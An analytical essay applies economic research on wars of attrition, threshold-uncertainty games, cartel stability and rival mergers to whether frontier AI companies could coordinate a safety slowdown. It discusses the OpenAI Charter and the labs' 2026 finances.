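*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2013) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of exit, in which each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. At two American universities, 190 people played 20 rounds each, with a new partner every round. Two players shared a market, and each earned 100 points a second while both stayed. If one permanently left, the other earned 400 a second. Each player also had a private cost per second, drawn at random and usually above 100, so most players lost points until someone left. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second.

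Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half of the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. A player with a cost below 100 makes a profit even in a shared market and never needs to leave. The chance of meeting such a rival was about 2% with the narrow range and 14% with the wide one, so players should give up sooner with the wide range. By the model's equation, a player with a cost of 200 should hold out for 87 seconds with the narrow range and 63 with the wide one. With a cost of 300, the times fall to about 9 and 7 seconds.

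The theory predicted behavior well. In the last ten rounds, when players had some experience, the higher-cost player left first in 76% of pairs and the lower-cost player in 18%. In the rest, the round ended before either left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost player almost always left first. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. Fights were shorter with the wide range of costs, which supports the idea that a company can shorten a fight by looking as if it might never need to quit.

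Oprea and colleagues also varied how players bore the cost of staying in the market. Some paid it out of a starting balance, while others gave up income they could have earned elsewhere. The two groups behaved alike, even though many people mind a loss more than a missed gain. But the average participant took home about $15 and nobody could finish in debt, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who think leaving would be fatal. Players also changed partners every round, so they couldn't build a lasting reputation.

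People may even give up earlier than the theory predicts. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2010), in *Less fighting than expected*, ran wars of attrition and related auctions with 282 participants in Mannheim. Two players competed for a prize of 100 points, and each paid a private cost per second until one of them quit. When players watched the clock and saw their costs rise, they held out for about 18% less time than predicted. When they entered a maximum time in advance, the shortfall was about 8%, which could have been chance.

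Players behaved about the same whether they kept a partner for six rounds or changed every round, so secret cooperation probably doesn't explain the early exits. They also didn't move closer to the prediction with practice. A dislike of risk would make people quit earlier in this game, but Hörisch and Kirchkamp could not explain why a live clock made so much difference.

The result is only mildly reassuring about AI companies, because they don't pay for everything second by second. A company that signs a computing contract with minimum payments commits part of its spending before it learns whether a rival will quit. This resembles a different kind of auction, in which each player names a sum in advance and pays all of it whether or not they win. Participants in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's experiment bid about 13% too much under this rule. That excess could have been due to chance, but four of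 the five earlier experiments that Hörisch and Kirchkamp list with the same rule found clear overbidding.

The theory did worse when players knew one another's costs. Oprea and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which three players with this knowledge each waited for someone else to volunteer. The player who should have volunteered, according to the theory, did so only 41% of the time. This experiment suggests that a company everyone knows to be weaker might stay and fight, although in theory it should leave on the first day.

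### How long American cinemas stayed open

In the 1950s, American cinemas lost much of their audience to television. The share of households with a television rose from less than one in ten in 1950 to almost nine in ten by 1960. A typical cinema had a single screen and mostly fixed costs, so it couldn't scale down as its audience shrank and had to either bear the losses or close. Takahashi (2015), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, used these closures to estimate how much competition delays exit.

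The data come from yearbooks for 1949 to 1955 that list every American cinema, and from figures on television ownership in each county. Takahashi kept only counties with ten cinemas or fewer. Closures in counties with one cinema show how television affected an owner who had no rival to outlast, while closures in counties with several cinemas also reflect competition. Takahashi fitted a version of Fudenberg and Tirole's model to these closures, then simulated what would have happened if cinemas had known each other's costs, and what would have happened if they had timed their closures to maximize their combined profits.

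On average, cinemas closed 2.7 years later than would have been best for their joint profits. In the median county, the delay cost them 4.9% of those profits. Wars of attrition, in which cinemas in this model stay open at a loss because they are uncertain about rivals' costs, account for only 3.7% of the delay, or about five weeks.

Almost all of the rest has a simpler cause. Suppose two cinemas in a town each make $10,000 a year, and either would make $50,000 if the other closed. Both are profitable, so neither owner has a reason to close, even though closing one would raise their combined profit by $30,000. The owner who closed would get none of that gain. Similarly, an AI company that still covers its costs can stay in the market for years without being stubborn or mistaken about its rivals.

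The 2.7-year figure depends on the model, since nobody can observe when the cinemas would have closed under a common owner. The yearbooks also give only the year of each closure. But cinemas closed at a higher rate where they had more competitors, a pattern visible without the model. This fits the theory that firms leave crowded markets quickly because few expect to survive.

Bookselling may offer an example of a longer and more painful wait. Borders and Barnes & Noble were both losing customers to Amazon. Borders began losing money in 2006 but cut its superstores only from 528 in 2005 to 511 in 2009. It went bankrupt in 2011. Takahashi suggests the two chains were trying to outlast each other. The bank Credit Suisse estimated that the survivor, Barnes & Noble, would pick up more than half of the business from the stores Borders was closing.

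### Whether the larger firm leaves first

Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) predicted that in a shrinking
industry, the larger of two equally efficient firms would leave first. Suppose a market's annual revenue starts at $12 million and falls steadily by $1 million a year. The large firm costs $6 million a year to run and the small one $3 million, and they split the revenue in proportion to their size. After year three, both lose money as long as both stay.

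Alone in the market, the large firm could cover its costs until year six and the small one until year nine. If the small firm stayed until year six, it would lose $1.5 million by then but earn $4.5 million afterward with the market to itself. It would therefore profit from waiting until the large firm could no longer cover its costs even alone. The large firm can work this out too, so it leaves in year three rather than trying to outlast the small firm.

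Takahashi notes that the same theory allows an inefficient firm to outlast an efficient one. The small firm in the example could have somewhat higher unit costs and still win, because it needs less revenue to survive alone. But in the laboratory experiments, both players needed the same market and differed only in their costs, so the one with lower costs should win.

Takahashi's study can't show whether size matters, because its model gives all the open cinemas in a county the same revenue. It cites Lieberman (1990) and Baden-Fuller (1989), among others, for comparing firms' characteristics with their decisions to close. Baden-Fuller studied British steel castings, for which demand fell by 42% between 1975 and 1981. Any such comparison has to separate size from efficiency, because a small plant might close early if it is expensive to run, even though a small firm with the same unit costs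 as its rival would have stayed open.

The argument that the larger firm leaves first doesn't apply to frontier AI. It works backward from a date after which the large firm could not survive even as a monopolist. If demand keeps growing, there is no such date, and the large firm has no reason to expect to lose. Its size may even help if investors are more willing to finance a company that already has many customers.

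### What changes when demand is growing

Growing demand probably makes the wait longer. When Takahashi simulated cinemas with constant audiences instead of shrinking ones, the part of the delay caused by uncertainty about rivals rose from about five weeks to more than a year. Rivals have more reason to wait when demand is steady than when it is shrinking, because waiting doesn't get more expensive every year and the winner keeps its prize for longer. If demand were growing, the prize would increase while the rivals fought over it.

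But growth can also end a war of attrition without anyone leaving, if the market becomes big enough for every company to cover its costs and make money. This would ease the commercial contest but not the safety contest. Costs also matter, because a market that doubles every year can't support everyone if each new model costs three times as much as the last.

Those who gave up in these studies also had reasonable alternatives. A cinema owner could sell the building or put it to another use, and participants in the experiments could go home with their earnings. Google and Meta could survive leaving the frontier because they have other profitable businesses. A company that does little besides build and sell frontier models has a much worse alternative, so under the concession formula it would be slower to give up. Five weeks of loss-making delay among cinemas therefore does not indicate how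 long AI companies would hold out.

AI companies can also raise new money during the contest. Laboratory players had a fixed balance, and in Oprea and colleagues' experiment only three used theirs up. We can't learn from the laboratory or the cinemas how long a company would stay in the contest in the hope of another funding round.

### Groups that must avoid a shared loss

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied groups that had to make sacrifices together to prevent a disaster. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and another €20 that they couldn't spend. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the pool had fewer than a certain number of chips, everyone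 lost €15.

In AI terms, a chip is a bit of progress that a company gives up for safety. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and made nonbinding pledges of how many chips they would each contribute.

When the students knew they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one person caused the failure by contributing much less than promised. When they knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group failed. Only one of the ten bought enough to have any chance of success, and that chance was 7%. The groups had pledged about 158 chips on average but bought 77.

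The reason is that an uncertain target spreads the benefit of reaching it across many chips. If a group knows it needs 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays. The students therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma, because a chip that cost €1 was worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the ten members together.

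If the possible targets span R chips, an extra €1 chip is worth buying when

0.05 + 15/R ≥ 1,

so R can be at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. With a narrower range, the game has a safe equilibrium in which everyone contributes enough, although contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the same two economists tested this dividing line with five different ranges and 100 students for each.

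| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 possible chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. With the range of 10, the six groups that weren't certain to be safe each had at least a 30% chance of being safe. The results for the known target and the widest range match those from 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same games rather than a replication.

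*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) provides independent evidence. In its experiment, 40 groups of six played for ten rounds, so players could see what the others had given before giving more. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what was left if the group gave too little. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss on average when players knew they needed $120 in total, but a 42% chance when the total needed could be anything up to $240.

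That is much better than in the German experiments, and Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does less damage when a game has several rounds. But part of the difference arises because the range starts at zero, so every dollar buys some safety, whereas the German students got no protection until they had bought 100 chips.

In two other versions, players learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Narrowing it to $84–$156 didn't help, but narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the chance of avoiding the loss to 61%, although with only ten groups this could have been luck. With the narrowest range, $22 from each player would have made the group safe. Most groups aimed for about $20 each, and only two of the ten gave enough to be certain.

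Uncertainty also seems to matter more when safety requires a bigger sacrifice. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, 750 people played a similar game online. When groups had to give up half of their money to reach the expected target, all of them did so if they knew the target and 80% did if they didn't. When they had to give up three-quarters, only 64% did so even when they knew the target, and 28% did when they didn't.

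Some of these groups learned halfway through that the danger was closer than they had thought. They then gave more, but at most 36% reached the new target, which was not clearly better than the success rate of groups that had faced the higher uncertain target from the start. An AI agreement could face the same problem if evidence of danger came only after companies had spent years setting an easier pace.

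### An unknown danger point in AI

In AI, nobody can even assign odds to the levels of capability at which disaster might begin. Hurlstone and colleagues report that uncertainty also undermined cooperation in experiments where players didn't know the probabilities. If companies believe disaster could begin anywhere within a very wide range, a company that shows a little restraint reduces its own risk only slightly but loses business immediately. Every company could sincerely favor a slowdown and still restrain itself too little.

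The experiments also give reason to discount promises. Students who faced an uncertain target pledged about as much as those who knew it, and then bought half as many chips. They told Barrett and Dannenberg that they used proposals to encourage others to contribute. The four biggest AI companies publicly supported a slower pace in September 2026. They may have been sincere, but they would have said much the same if each mainly hoped that the others would slow down.

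AI companies do not necessarily have to locate the danger to within a few percent, though, because the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can withstand depends on how the loss compares with the cost of preventing it. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the same formula would have made full cooperation an equilibrium even with a range of 100 chips. An experiment can't easily test losses that large, because participants can't lose more than the experimenters give them. The formula also implies that leaders who count the harm to everyone, and not only to their own profits, would be able to cooperate under much greater uncertainty.

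The experiments also differ from AI because every student's chip counted equally, so a group could make up for one member who bought few if the others bought more. In *Racing to Ruin*, restraint by followers can't make up for a leader that continues. Having three or four companies instead of ten players makes it easier to see who is slowing down, but it doesn't remove this problem.

When the natural danger is too uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty that is certain. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside it. AI companies could similarly agree on a ceiling for training compute and a definite response to anyone who exceeded it. Each company would then know exactly how much compute would trigger the penalty, even if nobody knew how much was dangerous. The other companies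 would have to notice a breach in time and be willing to respond.

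## Industries in which rivals merged, paid one another to leave or agreed to cut output

Rivals in a war of attrition could save money if one of them left early and shared in the winnings. In the earlier example, two companies each pay $10 billion a year to stay in. Winning is worth $100 billion and leaving costs $20 billion, so they fight for six years on average. Suppose they agree in advance that the survivor will pay the other an amount T. The payment lowers the value of winning by T and raises the value of leaving by T, so the gap between them shrinks by 2T.

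| Payment to the company that leaves ($ billions) | Value of winning | Value of leaving | Mean time to the first exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | −20 | 6 years |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 4 years |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 2 years |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | No reason to fight |

If the payment were $70 billion, leaving would be worth $50 billion and staying only $30 billion, so each company would try to leave first.

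Companies usually have to negotiate the payment and who leaves at the same time. If each expects to lose $20 billion by fighting, the one that leaves gains from any payment above zero, and the survivor gains from paying anything up to $120 billion. With such a wide range to negotiate over, holding out for a better share can become a war of attrition of its own.

Optimism can rule out a deal. The two companies have $80 billion to divide, which is the $100 billion value of winning minus the $20 billion cost of leaving. If each believes its rival is about to give up and expects $70 billion from fighting on, the one that leaves will demand at least $90 billion to cover that $70 billion and the cost of leaving. The survivor will pay no more than $30 billion, because a larger payment would leave it with less than it expects from fighting on. A payment can satisfy both only if their expectations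 add up to $80 billion or less.

Paying in shares can help because the survivor doesn't need to find the cash, and the two sides only have to agree on how to split the market's future value, not on how much it will be.

### Mergers that ended expensive fights

Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television began broadcasting to British homes by satellite in February 1989. British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB) followed in the spring of 1990 with its own satellite and incompatible equipment. The two bid against each other for Hollywood films and together lost roughly £10 million a week. In November 1990 they merged into British Sky Broadcasting, and each side's owners took half the shares. Sky's managers ran the new company and closed BSB's satellite system, which left BSB's customers with useless dishes. The merged company made its first operating profit in 1992 but still had more than £1 billion of debt.

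The American satellite radio companies XM and Sirius had also spent heavily on separate satellites, programs and deals with carmakers. In February 2007 they announced a merger that would again give each side about half of the shares. When the Federal Communications Commission licensed satellite radio in 1997, it said that neither license holder could take control of the other, so the companies needed it to change its position. The Department of Justice decided not to challenge the merger, partly because subscribers rarely switched between the two systems and could listen to ordinary radio or portable music players instead. The Commission approved the merger in July 2008 by three votes to two, on conditions that included a three-year price cap.

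The approval took 17 months, and the merged company almost went bankrupt in early 2009. Liberty Media rescued it by lending it $530 million in return for a 40% stake. Two AI companies that had to wait as long for permission to merge would probably keep training new models, since each would need them if the regulator refused.

Uber left Southeast Asia and China in exchange for stakes in its rivals there. In March 2018 it sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for 27.5% of the company and a seat on Grab's board. At Grab's valuation of about $6 billion, the stake was worth roughly $1.6 billion. Two years earlier, Uber had made a similar deal with Didi in China, where it had been losing about $1 billion a year.

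Singapore's competition regulator found that Grab's fares, after discounts, rose by 10% to 15% after its deal with Uber and that Grab then held about 80% of the market. In September 2018 the regulator fined the two companies a total of S$13 million (about US$9.5 million) and ordered Grab to end its exclusivity arrangements with drivers. The Philippine regulator fined them another 16 million pesos for breaking the conditions it had set while it reviewed the deal. But Uber kept its stake in Grab, which kept the business it had acquired from Uber. The Singapore fine was less than 1% of what Uber received, so it gave companies little reason to avoid such deals.

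Uber could leave Southeast Asia and remain a large company elsewhere, but a company that does little besides build frontier models would have little business left if it stopped. It would need a much larger payment to quit, and if its leaders also fear what a rival would do with the technology, they would want a say in how the merged company is run as well as a share of its profits.

### When a regulator allows competitors to merge

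American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines measure concentration by squaring each company's market share in percentage points and adding the results. As a first test, the guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this score by more than 100 points to a total above 1,800. If two of four AI labs with 25% of the market each merged, the score would rise from 2,500 to 3,750, so the merger would fail this test by a wide margin.

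The companies could then argue that one of them would have gone out of business anyway. This failing-firm defense requires that that company be unable to pay its debts in the near future, have no prospect of recovering through bankruptcy proceedings, and have looked in good faith for another buyer that would harm competition less. The European Commission applies a similar test.

The defense therefore comes too late to save most of the cost of a war of attrition. In the example, a merger on the first day would save the two companies $120 billion on average, but neither is failing then. By the time one of them is, they have already spent the money. An AI company that investors will still finance would also struggle to show that it can't pay its debts, however large its losses.

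The failing-firm test does not cover whether having fewer competitors would make a technology safer. However, governments have sometimes put another public interest ahead of competition. In October 2008, during the banking crisis, British ministers let Lloyds TSB take over HBOS to protect financial stability, although the Office of Fair Trading had warned that the merger would probably reduce competition. The ministers first had to add financial stability to the grounds on which they could intervene. A government that considered an AI race dangerous could do something similar for safety.

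### Irish beef processors who paid others to close

Competitors can also pay some firms to leave the industry instead of merging with them. In the late 1990s, Irish beef processors had far more slaughtering capacity than they needed. A study for the government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, and having those that stayed compensate those that left. In 2002 the ten main processors, which had about 93% of the market, set up a society to carry out a version of the plan. The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) describes the terms of their arrangement.

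Processors that together slaughtered 420,000 cattle a year, about a quarter of active capacity, would leave. Those that stayed would pay a levy of €2 a head on their usual number of cattle and €11 on every animal above that number. If they took over all the leavers' cattle, the higher levy would raise about €4.6 million a year, so most of the money would come from the companies that gained business.

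In return, the leavers would close their plants, not allow the land to be used for beef processing for five years, and stay out of the Irish market for two years. They could sell their equipment only abroad, or to the remaining processors as spares and backup.

The court ruled that the plan restricted competition by its very purpose, so nobody had to prove that it had harmed customers. The processors' wish to deal with a crisis in their industry was irrelevant at this stage. The court objected to the €11 levy because it discouraged the remaining companies from growing, and to the limits on plants and land because they kept newcomers out. Companies gain little from paying a rival to leave if the rival, or whoever buys its plant, can start again the next year. The limits on plants and land helped prevent this, but they were also part of what made the plan unlawful.

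The processors could still ask for an exemption. CCPC's *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, an account by Ireland's competition regulator, lists four conditions: the plan had to improve production or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include no unnecessary restrictions and leave enough competition in the market. The society withdrew its claim in January 2011, after more than seven years and before the High Court had ruled on it, and agreed to pay much of the regulator's costs.

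An AI fund that paid some labs to stop would look much like the Irish plan. Its members could cite safety when asking for an exemption, but if they included every leading lab, they would struggle to show that enough competition remained. They might also face private lawsuits. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement only to slow down. A merger would go through a different review. The European court noted that, without the plan, the processors could have improved their profits only by competing harder or by merging.

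### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or limit output. Its members face some of the same problems as companies that agree to slow down, because each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, but many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades.

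Most of these figures come from cartels that were discovered, often by a prosecutor, and nobody knows whether hidden cartels last longer. Zhou reports in *Evaluating Leniency* that the international cartels Levenstein and Suslow later studied lasted eight years on average.

A cartel can hold only if each member earns more by staying than by cheating once and losing the cartel. Suppose four companies equally share a profit of $4 billion per period, and a cheater could take all of it for one period before the cartel collapses and profits fall to zero. If a dollar due next period is worth 90 cents today, a member's $1 billion share is worth $10 billion in total, more than the $4 billion from cheating, so it keeps the agreement. With n equal members, a dollar due next period must be worth at least 1 − 1/n dollars today, which is 50 cents for two companies, 75 cents for four and 90 cents for ten.

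If one of the four companies has a 20% chance of going bankrupt before each new period, a dollar in the next period is worth only 72 cents to it. The value of its share of the cartel then falls to about $3.6 billion, less than the $4 billion it could get by cheating. Companies that put short-term cash ahead of later profits are therefore bad partners. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, found that members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep to the agreement.

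In AI too, a lab that is losing commercially has the least to gain from a long slowdown, and the other labs can't punish it much if it may soon leave the market anyway. Stronger rivals may also prefer driving it out to relying on its promises. They could remove this weakest member before a slowdown begins by paying it to leave or merging with it.

### Why honest members sometimes punish each other

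In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts would sooner or later destroy most cartels. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter explained price wars differently. In their model, a company sees that the market price has fallen but can't tell whether another member has secretly sold more or customers have bought less. If the members ignored such falls, anyone could cheat safely, so they respond with a temporary price war, and the prospect of one keeps them from cheating.

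Cartel members that start price wars when they suspect cheating also punish each other for bad luck. Suppose prices drop sharply in 5% of months when everyone complies and in 40% of months when someone cheats. A cartel that starts a price war after every sharp drop will have one about every 20 months even if no member ever cheats. If it waits for stronger evidence, it will have fewer false alarms, but cheating will be safer.

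AI companies would have a similar problem. If a company that had agreed to limit its training compute released a surprisingly good model, its rivals might not know whether it had exceeded the limit or found a better algorithm, and they might start racing even if it had kept to the agreement. A price war can end without lasting damage to the industry, but after a few months of racing, companies would still have what they had learned about building more capable models.

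Levenstein and Suslow's evidence suggests that threats alone are a poor way to hold an agreement together. In their study of 81 cartels, those that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to break up. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since members of a failing cartel have more to retaliate against. About a third of the cartels planned to compensate members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to collapse. Cartels that worked through a trade association were also less likely to fall apart on their own.

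An agreement on compute could include similar compensation. A company that exceeded its quota would pay the others a fixed price for each extra unit, so a small breach would lead to a payment instead of setting off a race. The price would have to be high enough that no company treated it as an ordinary cost of training. Compensation would prevent conflict among the companies, but it would not reduce any danger that the extra training had created.

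Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review found that the biggest problems for cartels were new competitors and disputes over how to change the agreement when conditions changed. Cheating was not the most common reason that cartels ended. Disputes sometimes became less frequent as members learned to work together, but new competitors became more likely with time because high prices attracted them and they needed time to build. AI changes much faster than most of the industries in these studies, so a slowdown agreement would need frequent revision, which would give its members more chances to disagree.

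The evidence on whether interest rates affect cartel stability is mixed. Changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels among the 81. But Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* analyzed more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found more breakups when real interest rates were high.

Members of a cartel earn more every month, whereas companies that agree to slow down for safety give up sales to reduce the chance of a disaster, and they can't observe that reduction. That probably makes a slowdown harder to sustain than a cartel. But most modern cartels have to hide from the authorities, while a lawful slowdown could use public reports and outside inspectors.

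### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI went further than any of these agreements in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safer project that is close to building AGI. The Charter leaves the details to later negotiations, but the typical trigger is a rival project that is more likely than not to succeed within two years.

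The promise was still formally in place in 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General (2025) had OpenAI agree to publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists using those principles among the company's commitments.

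On April 26, 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which doesn't mention the Charter's promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the new principles don't withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI's website still carried the clause in June. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That leaves room for a joint pause, but it is a much weaker commitment than the Charter's promise.

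Making OpenAI keep the promise would be difficult. The campaign group Not For Private Gain pointed out that, under OpenAI's earlier structure, a contract gave the Charter's principles priority over profit. The group's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) concludes that the promise survived the restructuring but does not legally bind the new company, because the company's certificate of incorporation omits it. The attorneys general could still object if OpenAI ignored its agreements with them.

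The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt the release of a model for safety reasons, and on safety questions the company's directors may consider only the mission. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also serve on the company's board. Those nine would have to decide whether a company they also direct should give up its main business.

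The trigger also depends on OpenAI judging that a rival is ahead, likely to succeed within two years and careful enough to deserve help. If two companies are close, each can reasonably say that the other isn't clearly ahead. The Charter also includes no payment for OpenAI's investors, so in the terms of the opening example, the company would be leaving with T at zero. OpenAI could negotiate a payment when the time came, but a rival that close to winning would have little reason to pay much.

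At least one merger between rival AI labs has been suggested. In November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic, according to press reports at the time. Amodei declined, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

### Where the work went when AI companies gave up

Several smaller companies stopped building their own leading models in 2024 after large technology companies hired their founders and much of their staff. The large companies paid mainly for licenses to the smaller companies' technology, and the smaller ones continued to exist. The amounts in the table come from press reports.

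| Company | Buyer and date | Approximate payment | What happened to the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Its founders built a new AI division at Microsoft, and Inflection turned to business software |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | Its chief executive went on to lead a research lab at Amazon |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Its co-founder Noam Shazeer returned to Google to help lead Gemini, and Character.AI relied more on other companies' models |

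The companies that gave up exited through these deals, but in each case their people continued similar work with more money and compute. Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI, which released its own large language model in August 2025 and announced a superintelligence team that November. The deals reduced the number of independent competitors in the commercial contest, but probably sped up the remaining companies in the safety contest.

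Work on xAI's Grok models also continued after SpaceX took over the company in February 2026. None of these deals required the buyer to slow development or move the staff it gained to safety work, though an exit-and-merge for safety would need to.

The sums paid in the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals are little help in estimating what it would cost to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to leave. All three startups were having trouble paying for the next generation of models, so their alternatives to a deal were poor. A leading lab's investors would want to be paid for its chance of winning the whole market. Few rivals could pay that in cash, so most would have to offer a merger in shares, and a merger of two leading labs would face a much harder review. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger but cleared it in September 2024 because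 Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

### The power of a single survivor

A merger could reduce the danger if it ended the fight for customers, which accounts for most of the risk in the *Racing to Ruin* example with two equal rivals. A merged company that already had all the customers would be in the same position as a company with a fixed market share, so the chance of disaster before it stopped would be about 22% instead of 78%.

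But a merger works only if no one else is close behind, and the merged company would have enormous power. Altman warns in *Our principles* against a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, describes competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power. The concern is reasonable, even though companies have an obvious interest in defending their place in the market. If the merged company became careless, no competitor could offer customers a safer product, and its employees would have nowhere else to do the same work. A government would probably want strong powers over the company before approving the merger, and the company's leaders might then prefer competition.

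The survivor might not stay alone for long either. Gojek, an Indonesian rival of Grab, began offering rides in Singapore about eight months after Uber left. Starting a frontier lab costs far more than starting a ride service, but much of what a new lab needs is researchers' knowledge. The Irish processors could close a slaughterhouse and keep its land out of use, but California, where most of the leading American labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from working for a competitor. Even if a survivor paid a rival's shareholders to close the company, the rival's former researchers could raise money for a new one, much as a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021.

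## What it costs an AI company to stop alone

A rival that wanted to buy out OpenAI or Anthropic would first have to estimate what the company would lose by leaving. In the attrition model, that loss is the gap between winning (W) and leaving (L). Outsiders can now roughly estimate it from Anthropic's prospectus and press reports of what OpenAI told its investors. Each company also went without its newest model for a time in 2026, Anthropic because of a government order and OpenAI by choice.

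### What the companies earn, lose and owe

Both companies' revenue grew by about half in the third quarter of 2026, but only OpenAI lost heavily on its ordinary business.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | About +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
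| Adjusted result as a share of revenue | +15% | −109% |

The adjusted results exclude employees' pay in shares. With all operating costs included, Anthropic lost $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, without which it would have made about $1.4 billion. OpenAI paid employees $2.6 billion in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), which would bring its loss to about $13.5 billion. The two companies' revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its portion of some of those sales, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter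 as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, and it must record a loss when those shares become more valuable, even though it spends no money.

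OpenAI's losses are growing in dollars, though not as a share of revenue. Its adjusted loss for the second and third quarters combined was $21 billion, about the same as its operating loss for all of 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft, a supplier and shareholder.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. The total is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that figure is too old for a close comparison.

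Google and Meta don't need their AI models to be profitable. In 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion and Meta made about $62 billion, mostly from advertising. Either could cover losses as large as OpenAI's for years without raising money. They would also lose less by quitting because they would still have their advertising businesses, but a smaller rival can't expect to outlast them if they stay.

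### What a company would have left

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. If it stopped developing models today but kept selling its existing ones, and its revenue then halved every year, its remaining sales would total about $98 billion. At the 30% margin that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, the profit on those sales would be about $29 billion. If revenue fell by only 10% a year, the profit would be about $190 billion.

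Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a price that briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By a rough estimate, its existing models account for 1% to 10% of that value, so most of the shareholders' investment would disappear if the company left the frontier.

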